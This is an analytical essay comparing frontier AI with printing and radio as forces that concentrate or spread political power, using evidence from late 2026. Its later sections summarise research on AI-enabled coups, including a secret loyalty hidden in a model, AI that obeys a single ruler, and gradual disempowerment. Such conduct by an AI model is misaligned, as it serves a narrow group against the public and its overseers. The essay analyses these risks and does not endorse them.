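The choice of end date can even reverse a result. RAND's *The Information Age and the Printing Press* mentions Carl Builder's argument that information technology could bring down the nation-state much as printing helped bring down the power of the Catholic Church. The analogy is reasonable if the history of printing ends with the pope's losses in the 1520s. By 1555, however, governments held much of what the pope had lost, and printing looks more like something that helped build the state. Likewise, the web of 2004 supports Benkler's hopes much better than the web of 2024 does.

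### Ranking the conditions

The ranking below is a judgement based on how many cases fit each condition and whether any of the evidence compares similar people or places. Neighboring conditions could easily swap positions.

| Rank | Condition | What it helps to explain | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak economies of scale or enforced interconnection | Whether a few firms end up running the system | Fairly strong |
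| 2 | Copying with no chokepoint that the ruler controls | Whether a ruler can stop a message | Fairly strong |
| 3 | Who held the system in a crisis | Who benefits from a centrally run medium | Fairly strong for radio, mixed for the internet |
| 4 | Organizations able to use the channel | Which group takes over | Moderate |
| 5 | Rulers who do not depend on the threatened incumbents | Whether a government lets the technology spread | Moderate |
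| 6 | Rival jurisdictions | Whether banned producers can continue | Moderate |
| 7 | Messages between people | Whether protests spread | Good for protest, weak for lasting power |
| 8 | Low entry cost | How many people can speak | Weak for power |

Scale and interconnection rank highest because they distinguish printing and email from the telegraph, network radio and internet search, and because market shares are easier to measure than influence. They explain little about governments, however. Chokepoints and control during a crisis matter more to whether a ruler falls. The German radio study gives control during a crisis better evidence than either of the top two conditions has, but it ranks third because several governments that had such control fell anyway.

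Messages between people rank low, even though some of the best studies in the field are about phones and protest, because the protesters so seldom kept what they had won. Low entry cost ranks last, although enthusiasts for a new medium usually mention it first. It gave many people a chance to speak, which was a real gain for those whom no printer or station would have accepted. But American radio and the web both began with cheap equipment and thousands of newcomers, and within about twenty years a few companies had most of the audience.

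## How frontier AI compares on those conditions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these are programs that write text and code and carry out long tasks on a computer. A developer trains a model by having thousands of chips adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Someone then runs the finished model on other chips, and customers use it by sending requests. Costs and owners differ so much between these stages that a single answer for all of AI would be misleading.

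### What it costs to train, run and use a model

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly cost more than $100 million to train (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Counterweights and Complementarities*). Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Four more years at that rate would multiply $100 million by about 33 (2.4⁴), to $3.3 billion. This is only an extrapolation, because the leading companies don't publish their current costs, but they are certainly raising enough money to spend that much. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

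Companies that follow the leaders can spend less to develop a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it spent about $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of a model it released in December 2024. The figure left out research and failed experiments, and DeepSeek could learn from what other companies had already tried.

Like producing a network radio program, training a model costs the same however many people it serves. A company that spends $3 billion on a model and has 100 million customers needs $30 from each to recover the cost, while a rival with a million customers needs $3,000. This helps to explain why the newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. The network effect is weak, though. Users gain little when their friends choose the same model, and businesses can often switch by changing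 a few lines of code. Switching will get harder if people let one company's assistant manage their email and store information about their affairs.

Using a model is cheap and getting cheaper. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) listed a price of $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it generated. By November, the prices were $8 and $40 for a better version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Sending in a book of 130,000 tokens and getting back a summary of 5,000 would have cost $1.55 in June and $1.24 in November.

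### Chips and data centers

Everyone who trains a frontier model needs advanced chips, and few companies can make them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, and Nvidia, in California, designs most of the ones AI developers buy. Printers never depended on so few suppliers, since paper mills and type founders worked all over Europe.

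The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls on Washington to keep such controls. Chinese developers are still not far from the frontier, although nobody knows how close they would be with all the chips they wanted.

Most developers also rent computers from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town, so a government can find it about as easily as it could find a radio mast. A trained model is easier to hide because it can run on a single server.

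### Why downloadable weights resemble a press

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured its lag as the time since a closed model on public sale first reached the same score on a general index of ability. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

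Other estimates are mostly longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can finish. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on tests with secret questions. The secret tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in hacking and other cybersecurity skills than Epoch AI's overall average.

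No one can revoke a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas an authority that licenses broadcasters chooses who transmits and can refuse to renew a licence. Anyone who has the weights can copy them for almost nothing, as Iranians copied cassettes, and can change them. DeepSeek's R1 model, for instance, avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions about those subjects and published the altered weights, which DeepSeek had no way to prevent.

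Rival jurisdictions also protect the release of open-weight models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have hurt American developers and users, but it would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing in China, just as Leipzig's rulers could not stop the printers in Wittenberg. This protection depends on the Chinese government, which could order its companies to stop publishing.

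The comparison with a printing press weakens when the owner tries to run the model. Raschka lists Amazon Ergo at 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 1,100 gigabytes of memory, while a good laptop has 16 or 32. A server that can hold them costs several hundred thousand dollars. Printers in the 1500s faced a similar expense, since a full set of equipment cost four to ten years of a skilled worker's wages. At $60,000 a year, that would be $240,000 to $600,000 today. Most people will rent a server instead, so they will again depend on a cloud company that can cut them off. Smaller models do run on a laptop, but they are much less capable.

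A printer who owned a press could also set any new text, but owning a model's weights doesn't let anyone make the next model. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, and none included a full account of the data. Users of these releases can adjust the model they have, but they must wait for a developer such as Moonshot or Amazon to release a substantially better one.

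The strongest models may also stay private. Raschka notes that companies could have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the true lag is longer than any of these estimates. A Basel reprint of Luther was as good as the Wittenberg original, but an open-weight model is always somewhat out of date. That matters a great deal to someone defending a bank against hackers with a newer model, though hardly at all to a village council that wants help with a petition.

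Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, doubt that open models will do enough to spread power, because the best closed models may keep their lead or because people may need capital to profit from open ones. The 2026 figures partly support both worries. But open models that lag by a few months still give millions of people a tool that no company could have sold them a year earlier and that no one can take back.

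### Who can refuse access

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Claude Mythos has fewer restrictions, and only approved organizations can use it. An early version went to about 150 organizations from April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). The US government helped Anthropic introduce the next version to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies. This is a kind of licensing in which a private company decides who qualifies.

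In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Separately, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement.

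The company may well have good reasons, since a model that finds flaws in software can help criminals as easily as defenders. But the pause still let a few executives decide what everyone else could use, and for a time it would leave the most capable models with the company and anyone it chose to admit. Competition limits that power. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A customer Anthropic turns away can therefore get something similar elsewhere fairly soon, unless Anthropic's rivals also pause.

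A government can also refuse to use a company's AI. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. When the company would not relax those terms, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and barred Claude from its own systems and from work contractors did for it. On September 25, 2026, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the Pentagon's actions in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

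The law covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's decision in the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and in the two sides' recent disagreement about its use in a military operation overseas. The court also held that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

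A federal court in California had ruled the opposite way in August, finding that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, partly because the two rulings conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

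So far neither side has made the other give way. Anthropic kept its terms and the Pentagon refused to be bound by them, so Anthropic lost a customer and the Pentagon lost a product. But other companies have seen that refusing can lose them a customer, and some may now agree to the government's terms before it threatens them. There are only a few suppliers for the government to persuade.

### Monitoring

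The best evidence on AI and political control concerns facial recognition rather than chatbots. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied its use in China. They combined records of almost 3 million government purchases from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial-recognition software the following quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras.

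Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the purchases worked, because people are more likely to protest in good weather and the police can't control it. Weather that would normally bring people out led to less unrest where the police had already bought more of the technology. The companies also benefited, producing about 49% more software in the two years after they won a government contract, some of it for commercial customers.

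The weather is a good source of chance variation in protest, but it did not determine which police forces bought cameras. A force that spent heavily on cameras may also have hired more informers. News reports could also miss more unrest where local officials are better at hiding it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Chinese officials believed in the technology than that it reduced protest by any particular amount. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same researchers, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, especially when they faced unrest.

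Language models could remove an older limit on monitoring, the time it takes people to read. Chinese censors in 2011 read posts by hand. A government checking a billion 50-token messages a day would need 200,000 readers if each could read 5,000 a day. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, sending those messages to a model would cost $400,000 a day, and getting a one-token verdict on each would add $40,000. The model would make mistakes, as tired human readers do. A cheaper model would probably do the job for a fraction of the price.

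Open weights let a dissident use a model without a company's permission, but they help the secret police watching her just as much, and the police can afford more servers. Anthropic can forbid domestic surveillance in its contracts and cut off a customer who breaks the rule, whereas Moonshot can't cut off a secret police force that has downloaded Kimi.

### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A radio preacher like Father Coughlin had to give all his listeners the same talk, whereas a model can answer each listener's objections and hold millions of conversations at once.

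Secret persuasion seems to be much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. It moved by 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

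The two studies suggest that AI can change people's minds when they engage with an argument, but that a company would struggle to shift opinion by slipping remarks into an assistant's everyday help. The second finding is reassuring, but eight weeks on one policy is a narrow test. An assistant that people consult for years about many subjects could have more influence, and so could one that leaves facts out instead of arguing.

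Who gains from open persuasion depends on who has the tools. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that special training could make a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. If that still holds, small parties and cranks, as well as governments, will have good AI persuaders. The scarce resource would then be willing listeners, and large platforms control much of the access to them.

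### Condition by condition

Some of the conditions have less direct evidence. Rulers have adopted AI eagerly for their armies and police, much as the Ottoman sultans adopted guns, but we can't infer much from this about whether they will let the public have it. Capable organizations can buy more computing and have more records to feed into a model. But a small group can now do work that used to take a large staff, so AI may either widen the advantage of capable organizations or help small groups make up for lacking it. Chatbots mostly connect people to a company's computers rather than to each other, so they do less than phones did to help crowds gather.

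In a crisis, a company can switch off a model it hosts, and a government with authority over the company may be able to order it to. Downloaded weights would keep working for anyone with a server and electricity.

The table follows the earlier ranking of the eight conditions and adds monitoring and persuasion.

| Condition | Situation in late 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak economies of scale or enforced interconnection | Training favors a few large companies, but customers can still switch | Concentration in training, unclear in use |
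| Copying with no chokepoint that the ruler controls | Anyone can copy published weights, but not the newest models or the chips | Dispersion, with a lag of months |
| Who holds the system in a crisis | Companies and their governments can cut off hosted models | Concentration, less so for downloaded models |
| Organizations able to use the channel | Large organizations can buy more, small ones need fewer staff | Unclear |
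| Rulers who do not depend on the threatened incumbents | Governments want AI for themselves | Unclear |
| Rival jurisdictions | Chinese and American companies both publish weights | Dispersion |
| Messages between people | People mostly exchange messages with a company's model | Unclear |
| Low entry cost | A few dollars to use a model, perhaps billions to train one | Dispersion in use, concentration in training |
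| Monitoring | Cameras and cheap automated reading | Concentration |
| Persuasion | Strong when open, weak when covert, and available to many | Unclear |

The assessment of copying could change fastest because it depends on a handful of companies that give away models they spent a great deal to train. They could stop at any time. The weights already published would still work, but within a year or so people using them would be well behind the frontier.

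## What the history implies for forecasts of AI's political effects

Forecasters disagree about how much those published weights will matter. Some expect AI to let a few companies or officials do without the people they now depend on. Others expect cheap AI to spread so widely that governments struggle to keep order. A third group expects slow change that depends on laws and institutions. Many argue by analogy, usually with printing, railroads or electricity, so the cases can show whether those comparisons hold.

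### Moving decisions to the center

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because people on the spot hold much of the necessary knowledge and find it hard to put into words. A shopkeeper, for instance, knows which customer always wants peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local know-how into data that headquarters can copy and by letting headquarters process far more of that data at once.

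Their model compares a business whose headquarters owns all the branches with one whose local managers own them. A manager's extra effort is worth λ times as much when headquarters runs several branches together. If the manager worked without headquarters, the effort would keep only a fraction α of its value. Suppose there are N similar branches, headquarters can keep track of K of them, and it can acquire the managers' know-how. Central ownership is then sure to produce more if

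λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

In a chain of 100 cafes with α = 0.2 and λ = 1.5, if headquarters can keep track of 25 cafes, the right-hand side is about 4.8 and the condition fails. Central ownership could still be better, but the model doesn't guarantee it. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, the right-hand side falls to about 1.2, so the condition holds and central ownership is better. If the managers' know-how can't be transferred, local ownership is always better.

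Something like this happened before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to instruct each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers chose what each store stocked. Between 1977 and 2007 single-store businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third, though chains had other advantages, such as cheaper supplies.

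Evidence from nineteenth-century America complicates the prediction that local managers will decide less. Federal offices with easier contact with Washington had more managers, apparently because Washington could catch the dishonest ones. AI may therefore lead headquarters to take over decisions it had left to local staff because it lacked the knowledge to make them, as at the cookie company, and to delegate decisions it had kept because it didn't trust local staff.

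Knowledge can also move from the center to local staff. Planning software gave plant managers more autonomy in the factories that Bloom and colleagues studied, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that their argument can reverse when a branch can acquire what headquarters knows. A nurse with a good medical model may need to ask a specialist less often. But neither she nor a federal manager becomes independent, because a superior can still overrule or dismiss them. The cases support the forecast about who will have the final say better than the one about who will make everyday decisions.

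Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that work against centralization. People still handle rare situations better than AI when there is little data on them. Some decisions can't wait for a distant controller, as with a rover on Mars, which may wait 21 minutes for a signal to go to Earth and back. Laws may require a human doctor or judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, but better AI doesn't change laws by itself, and governments don't always use the control a technology offers. When London could telegraph an order to Ceylon in four hours, it still handled most of the island's business by letter.

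### Weaker governments and cheap copies

The economist Samuel Hammond worries about governments becoming too weak as well as too strong. His *AI and Leviathan* (2023) compares AI to glasses that let everyone see through walls, and draws a parallel with printing in the English Civil War. He expects either a state with surveillance everywhere or a collapse of institutions. In the third part of the essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation published, he argues that AI will make it much easier to find information, make bargains and enforce them, and that institutions designed for a time when these things were harder will stop working. He thinks slow governments will lose ground to private organizations that adopt AI faster. In an interview with Forethought, a research group, he discusses people flooding courts and regulators with AI-written filings.

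*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) calls the two dangers a "despotic Leviathan" and an "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. A forecast that allows two opposite outcomes is hard to prove wrong unless it specifies when to expect each.

The English Civil War is weaker support for a forecast of collapse than it looks. Authority had begun to break down before the presses were free, and after licensing ended for good in 1695, England had both a free trade in printing and a strong government. No new medium in the thirteen cases left a country without a working state for long. Some organized group usually took over the old ruler's power.

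The historical cases offer little evidence about whether AI will overload courts. A printer could make a thousand copies of one petition, but a person still had to write each new one. AI can write a thousand different lawsuits, and judges would have to read them all or trust another AI to do so.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC, also compares AI with printing but draws a calmer conclusion. In Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024), he writes that more than 8,000 open-source generative models were available on one website, and that no one can control a technology that others can copy and improve. He therefore wants governments to regulate AI's effects, such as fraud and discrimination. He cites as a precedent Pope Leo X, who could not control the presses and so in 1515 forbade anyone to publish a book without the Church's approval. Wheeler calls the order ham-handed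 but thinks Leo was right to target the technology's effects.

The order also failed, since Luther's theses appeared two years later. Catholic censorship worked better once local governments enforced it. Governments did sometimes control the presses themselves, as when the English Crown kept nearly all printing in London and two university towns for decades. AI has chokepoints that printing lacked, above all the supply of advanced chips, so controlling the technology may be easier than Wheeler suggests. The number of open models matters less than how good the best ones are and how many companies can afford to make the next ones. His advice about fraud is still sensible, because a victim's loss is the same whichever model the criminal used.

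Wheeler also writes that printing "democratized" inquiry, the word Drimmer objects to. It fits AI's users better than its producers.

### How a 1998 comparison with printing turned out

In comparing the internet with printing for RAND, James Dewar made a forecast that is old enough to check. He thought the press changed Europe because it was the first true "one-to-many" medium, and he expected networked computers, the first true "many-to-many" medium, to change society as deeply. He also thought unintended consequences would dominate and the full effects would take decades to appear.

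He was right that the internet would matter but too cautious about how fast it would spread. He made a deliberately conservative projection that by 2010 half of American households would have a computer and 30% would be online. By then, more than three-quarters had a computer and about 70% were online.

He was mostly wrong that copyright would not work on networked computers. American sales of recorded music fell by about half in the fifteen years after 1999, but they recovered when listeners began paying for streaming. Large platforms now automatically check uploads for copyrighted material. Copyright became easier to enforce once most people were using a few services.

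Dewar's essay did not predict that concentration, although a colleague had raised the example of radio. The colleague pointed out that anyone could buy a transmitter in the mid-1920s, but a shortage of frequencies and government regulation kept individual broadcasting from catching on. Dewar replied in a footnote that computer networks had no such shortage. But radio was still the better analogy for predicting who would end up in control, because NBC and CBS grew largely by sharing programs to save money, and size later gave Google and Facebook advantages too.

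His main advice was to regulate the internet as little as possible, because the countries that regulated printing least had gained the most. One of his examples was the suppression of printing in the Islamic world, but historians now doubt that the Ottoman sultans banned printing. China has since censored its internet heavily while building some of the world's largest internet companies.

Dewar spent four weeks on the essay, called it speculation and warned that the internet might not develop as printing had. Almost any outcome would have fitted his prediction about unintended consequences. He predicted the size of the change much better than he predicted who would gain from it, and forecasts about power need to identify who will gain.

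### Railroads and slow change

In *AI's railroad to corruption* (November 2026), the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman compares AI with the American railroads of the late nineteenth century. He cites an estimate that the United States will spend $10.3 trillion on data centers from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. Railroads took 2.24% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890. Only the richest companies can invest on that scale, so he expects them to gain wealth and then political influence, as the railroad owners did. Reforms such as the secret ballot came decades later.

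The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* gives a smaller figure for 2026 alone, $670 billion in planned AI spending by four companies. That is 2.1% of GDP, about the same share as railroads took in the 1850s. An interview about railroad history by the journalist Derek Thompson supports the political half of the analogy. It describes how the transcontinental railroads created modern lobbying, did favors for "friends" in politics and banking, and set off repeated economic crashes when they failed.

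The telegraph fits this pattern, since Western Union gave politicians free telegrams while it fought off public ownership. But heavy spending alone doesn't determine who gains power. The United States also spent heavily on interstate highways, which governments own. A farmer served by only one railroad had to pay what it charged, while most businesses that use AI can still switch to another model. Railroads also strengthened the federal government by helping it supervise its distant offices. A crash in AI could concentrate power by bankrupting the smaller developers, or spread it by leaving cheap computers for new ones.

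Zuckerman also fears that AI companies will have hidden influence over people's choices, though the eight-week chatbot experiment found little effect from covert persuasion.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which did little for factories until owners rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers, a process that took decades. They argue that models may improve quickly, but organizations and laws will limit how fast society uses them. They also oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers, because that would concentrate power.

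The argument that AI will have slow effects because adoption is slow works better for the economy than for politics. A country's factories all have to change before its productivity rises much, but a single ministry can use a new technology to change who holds power. Radio reduced the Nazi vote before the Nazis took office and increased it within five weeks afterward. Chinese police bought more facial-recognition software in the quarter after local unrest. A threatened government may adopt AI long before the average hospital or insurance company does.

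Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, predicts that many people will use AI while few produce it, as happened with earlier kinds of computing. This fits late 2026 quite well. He also argues that no past technology caused a complete break, because new norms and institutions eventually made each one governable. But that process can take decades and can strengthen existing rulers. The Peace of Augsburg made the Reformation governable after 38 years by confirming each prince's control over his subjects' religion.

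If institutions decide the outcome, it matters which ones people change. The Oxford economist Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool and warns that without suitable measures AI could produce more inequality than anything before it. The cases give competition policy some support, since connections between rival services kept email open and helped independent telephone companies survive. They also show that governments rarely force large firms to connect with their rivals.

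### When rulers can replace the people they need

The best reason to doubt that any of these analogies will hold is that AI can do some of the work of officials, soldiers and employees, as well as carry messages to them as presses, telegraphs and radios did.

Rulers have always needed the cooperation of people who could refuse it. The shah of Iran fell after oil workers went on strike and the army declared itself neutral, and the Ottoman sultans needed scholars to vouch for them. Somebody's cooperation was necessary in all thirteen cases, so they can't show what would happen if nobody's were needed.

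*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that even a dictator relies on supporters who can abandon him. An army and police force of obedient drones and robots would remove that limit. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If one AI system with the same 90% chance of obeying controls all 20 units, the chance is 90%. Real commanders watch one another, so the true difference would be smaller, but the plan would still have fewer ways to fail if it depended on one decision instead of 20.

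*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could get such control. Leaders could openly build AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone at a developer could hide a secret loyalty in a model that the army later adopts. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out the coup. The 80,000 Hours show notes for an interview with Davidson, *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, add the historical argument that industrial countries needed educated citizens to compete, which helped democracy, and that AI could end that need.

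People can lose influence without anyone planning a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) worry that people will hand over control to AI step by step because competition rewards it. They quote an earlier scenario in which companies automate to act faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals also go faster. Each step makes sense for the company taking it. But if governments, economies and cultures no longer needed human work or consent, they would be under less pressure to serve people's interests.

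*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose power. Technologies have rarely developed so smoothly. Wars, strikes and new laws interrupted the growth of the telegraph and radio, and sometimes changed who owned them. But an interruption helps only if people use it to regain control. For example, the US government took over the telegraph wires in 1918 but returned them to the same companies a year later.

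Rulers have tried to obtain perfectly loyal servants before. The early Ottoman sultans took Christian boys from their families and trained them as Janissaries, so that they would depend on the sultan alone. Over time the Janissaries developed interests of their own, and in 1622 they overthrew and killed Sultan Osman II. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would differ because a government could store and copy an AI's loyalties unchanged. Their argument assumes developers can first control what an AI is loyal to, which they can't yet do reliably.

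There are good replies to the objection. AI in late 2026 mostly replaces work done on a computer, and governments still need people to arrest protesters and repair power lines. People's refusal to obey was also never a dependable protection. Iran's security forces killed thousands of people in January 2026, and hundreds of thousands of Rwandans took part in a genocide. Losing this protection would matter a great deal, but less than the fall of the shah alone suggests.

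AI systems can also refuse orders. If a developer trains a model not to help with a coup, and the training works, every copy should refuse, even where some human officers would have obeyed. But this protection depends on a few companies keeping it in place and on governments letting them, and Anthropic has already lost the Pentagon's business over a refusal.

Oil-rich monarchies are a partial precedent for a state that doesn't need its citizens' work. In a Forethought interview, Hammond treats the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government in a world of plenty. The Gulf monarchies have shared much of their wealth with their citizens but very little political power. They also rely on millions of foreign workers, so they don't show how a state that needs hardly any human labor would behave.

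None of these replies removes the problem, because the first will weaken as robots improve and the others describe protections that may fail. But some of the history is still relevant, because AI needs chips, electricity and suppliers, so chokepoints, economies of scale and rival governments will help determine who controls it. The cases are a much weaker guide to how much that control will be worth, which could be far more than control of a press or a radio network ever was.

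Expert opinion doesn't settle the question either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. On average, those who rated "power centralization" gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 11% if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Of all the experts, 23.5% named it among their three greatest concerns, the second-highest share among the 24 risks.

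The 18% covers more than the chance of a dictatorship. The definition of the risk also included unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or damage on the scale of a global democratic collapse. An expert who expected large financial losses and no change of government could reasonably have given a high number. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. The figures are good evidence that many specialists take concentration of power seriously, but weak evidence of how likely any particular form of it is.

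### What would change the forecast

Over the next few years, AI use will most likely keep spreading while a handful of companies make the best models. Whether this also concentrates political power depends on observable conditions. The thresholds below are judgements.

| Indicator | Late 2026 | Would make concentration more likely | Would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag | 3 to 4 months on several measures, 8 to 10 on secret tests | More than a year on secret tests, or Chinese companies stop publishing | Under 3 months on secret tests, with models that small organizations can afford to run |
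| Control of compute | A few cloud companies and one leading chip manufacturer | Their shares rise, or they refuse lawful customers | New chip suppliers and cloud companies win large shares |
| Licensing rules | No US ban on open weights | Short licences that officials can refuse at their discretion | Published criteria, long terms and appeals to a court |
| Rival suppliers | About four main sellers of closed models | Two or fewer, or an agreement on whom to refuse | More sellers, and customers who can take their data with them |
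| People who can refuse | Humans still do most of the work of armies and police | One person can command large forces through AI | Laws require several people's approval, and models refuse illegal orders |

If the open-weight lag stays under a year, governments will probably fail to keep capable AI from their opponents, much as Leipzig's rulers failed to keep out Luther's pamphlets. But a steady lag in months can hide a growing gap in capability if AI speeds up progress itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example for economies that also works for AI. If capability grows as e^t, a developer that is one unit of time ahead always has 2.7 times as much as its rival. If it grows as e^(t²), the same lead gives the developer about 20 times as much when the rival is at t = 1 and about 150 times as much when the rival is at t = 2. A steady lag of four months would then be evidence of growing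 concentration.

Control of compute matters most if the lag is short, because a model's weights are of little use without the hardware to run them. The Nation (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the cloud market. MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to share out data centers and essential parts of the chip supply, so that no single country can cut off the rest. Progress toward that would lower the estimate of concentration even if the same three companies remained the largest cloud providers.

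A licensing law for AI could concentrate power or spread it, depending on its terms. The Federal Radio Commission's three-month licences and vague standard let it repeatedly favor commercial stations, while a safety test that any competent developer can pass would exclude far fewer people. Having many suppliers also does less to spread power if they act together, as American broadcasters did to silence Father Coughlin. An agreement among AI companies to refuse a dangerous customer might be wise, but it would still show that they could refuse someone else.

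These readings are not independent. A chip shortage, for example, could both lengthen the lag and bankrupt a supplier. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that power will become much more concentrated within ten years. If a lag of more than a year is three times as likely if that happens as if it doesn't, seeing one should raise the estimate to 75%. A supplier's failure soon afterwards should raise it further, but by less than it would have alone, because the two may share a cause.

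Makrehchi proposes tests that could show whether history is still a useful guide. One is whether AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight. Another is whether labor markets, schools and laws adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. If AI systems did improve themselves this way and institutions were overwhelmed, precedents from printing and radio would deserve much less weight.

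The last row of the table should count for more than the others, although the cases provide the least evidence about it. Even in a country with ten AI suppliers and excellent open-weight models, competition among suppliers would give citizens little protection if the president could command the army and police through software that never refuses. Warning signs would include orders that reach weapons without passing through an officer, and government contracts that forbid a model to refuse.
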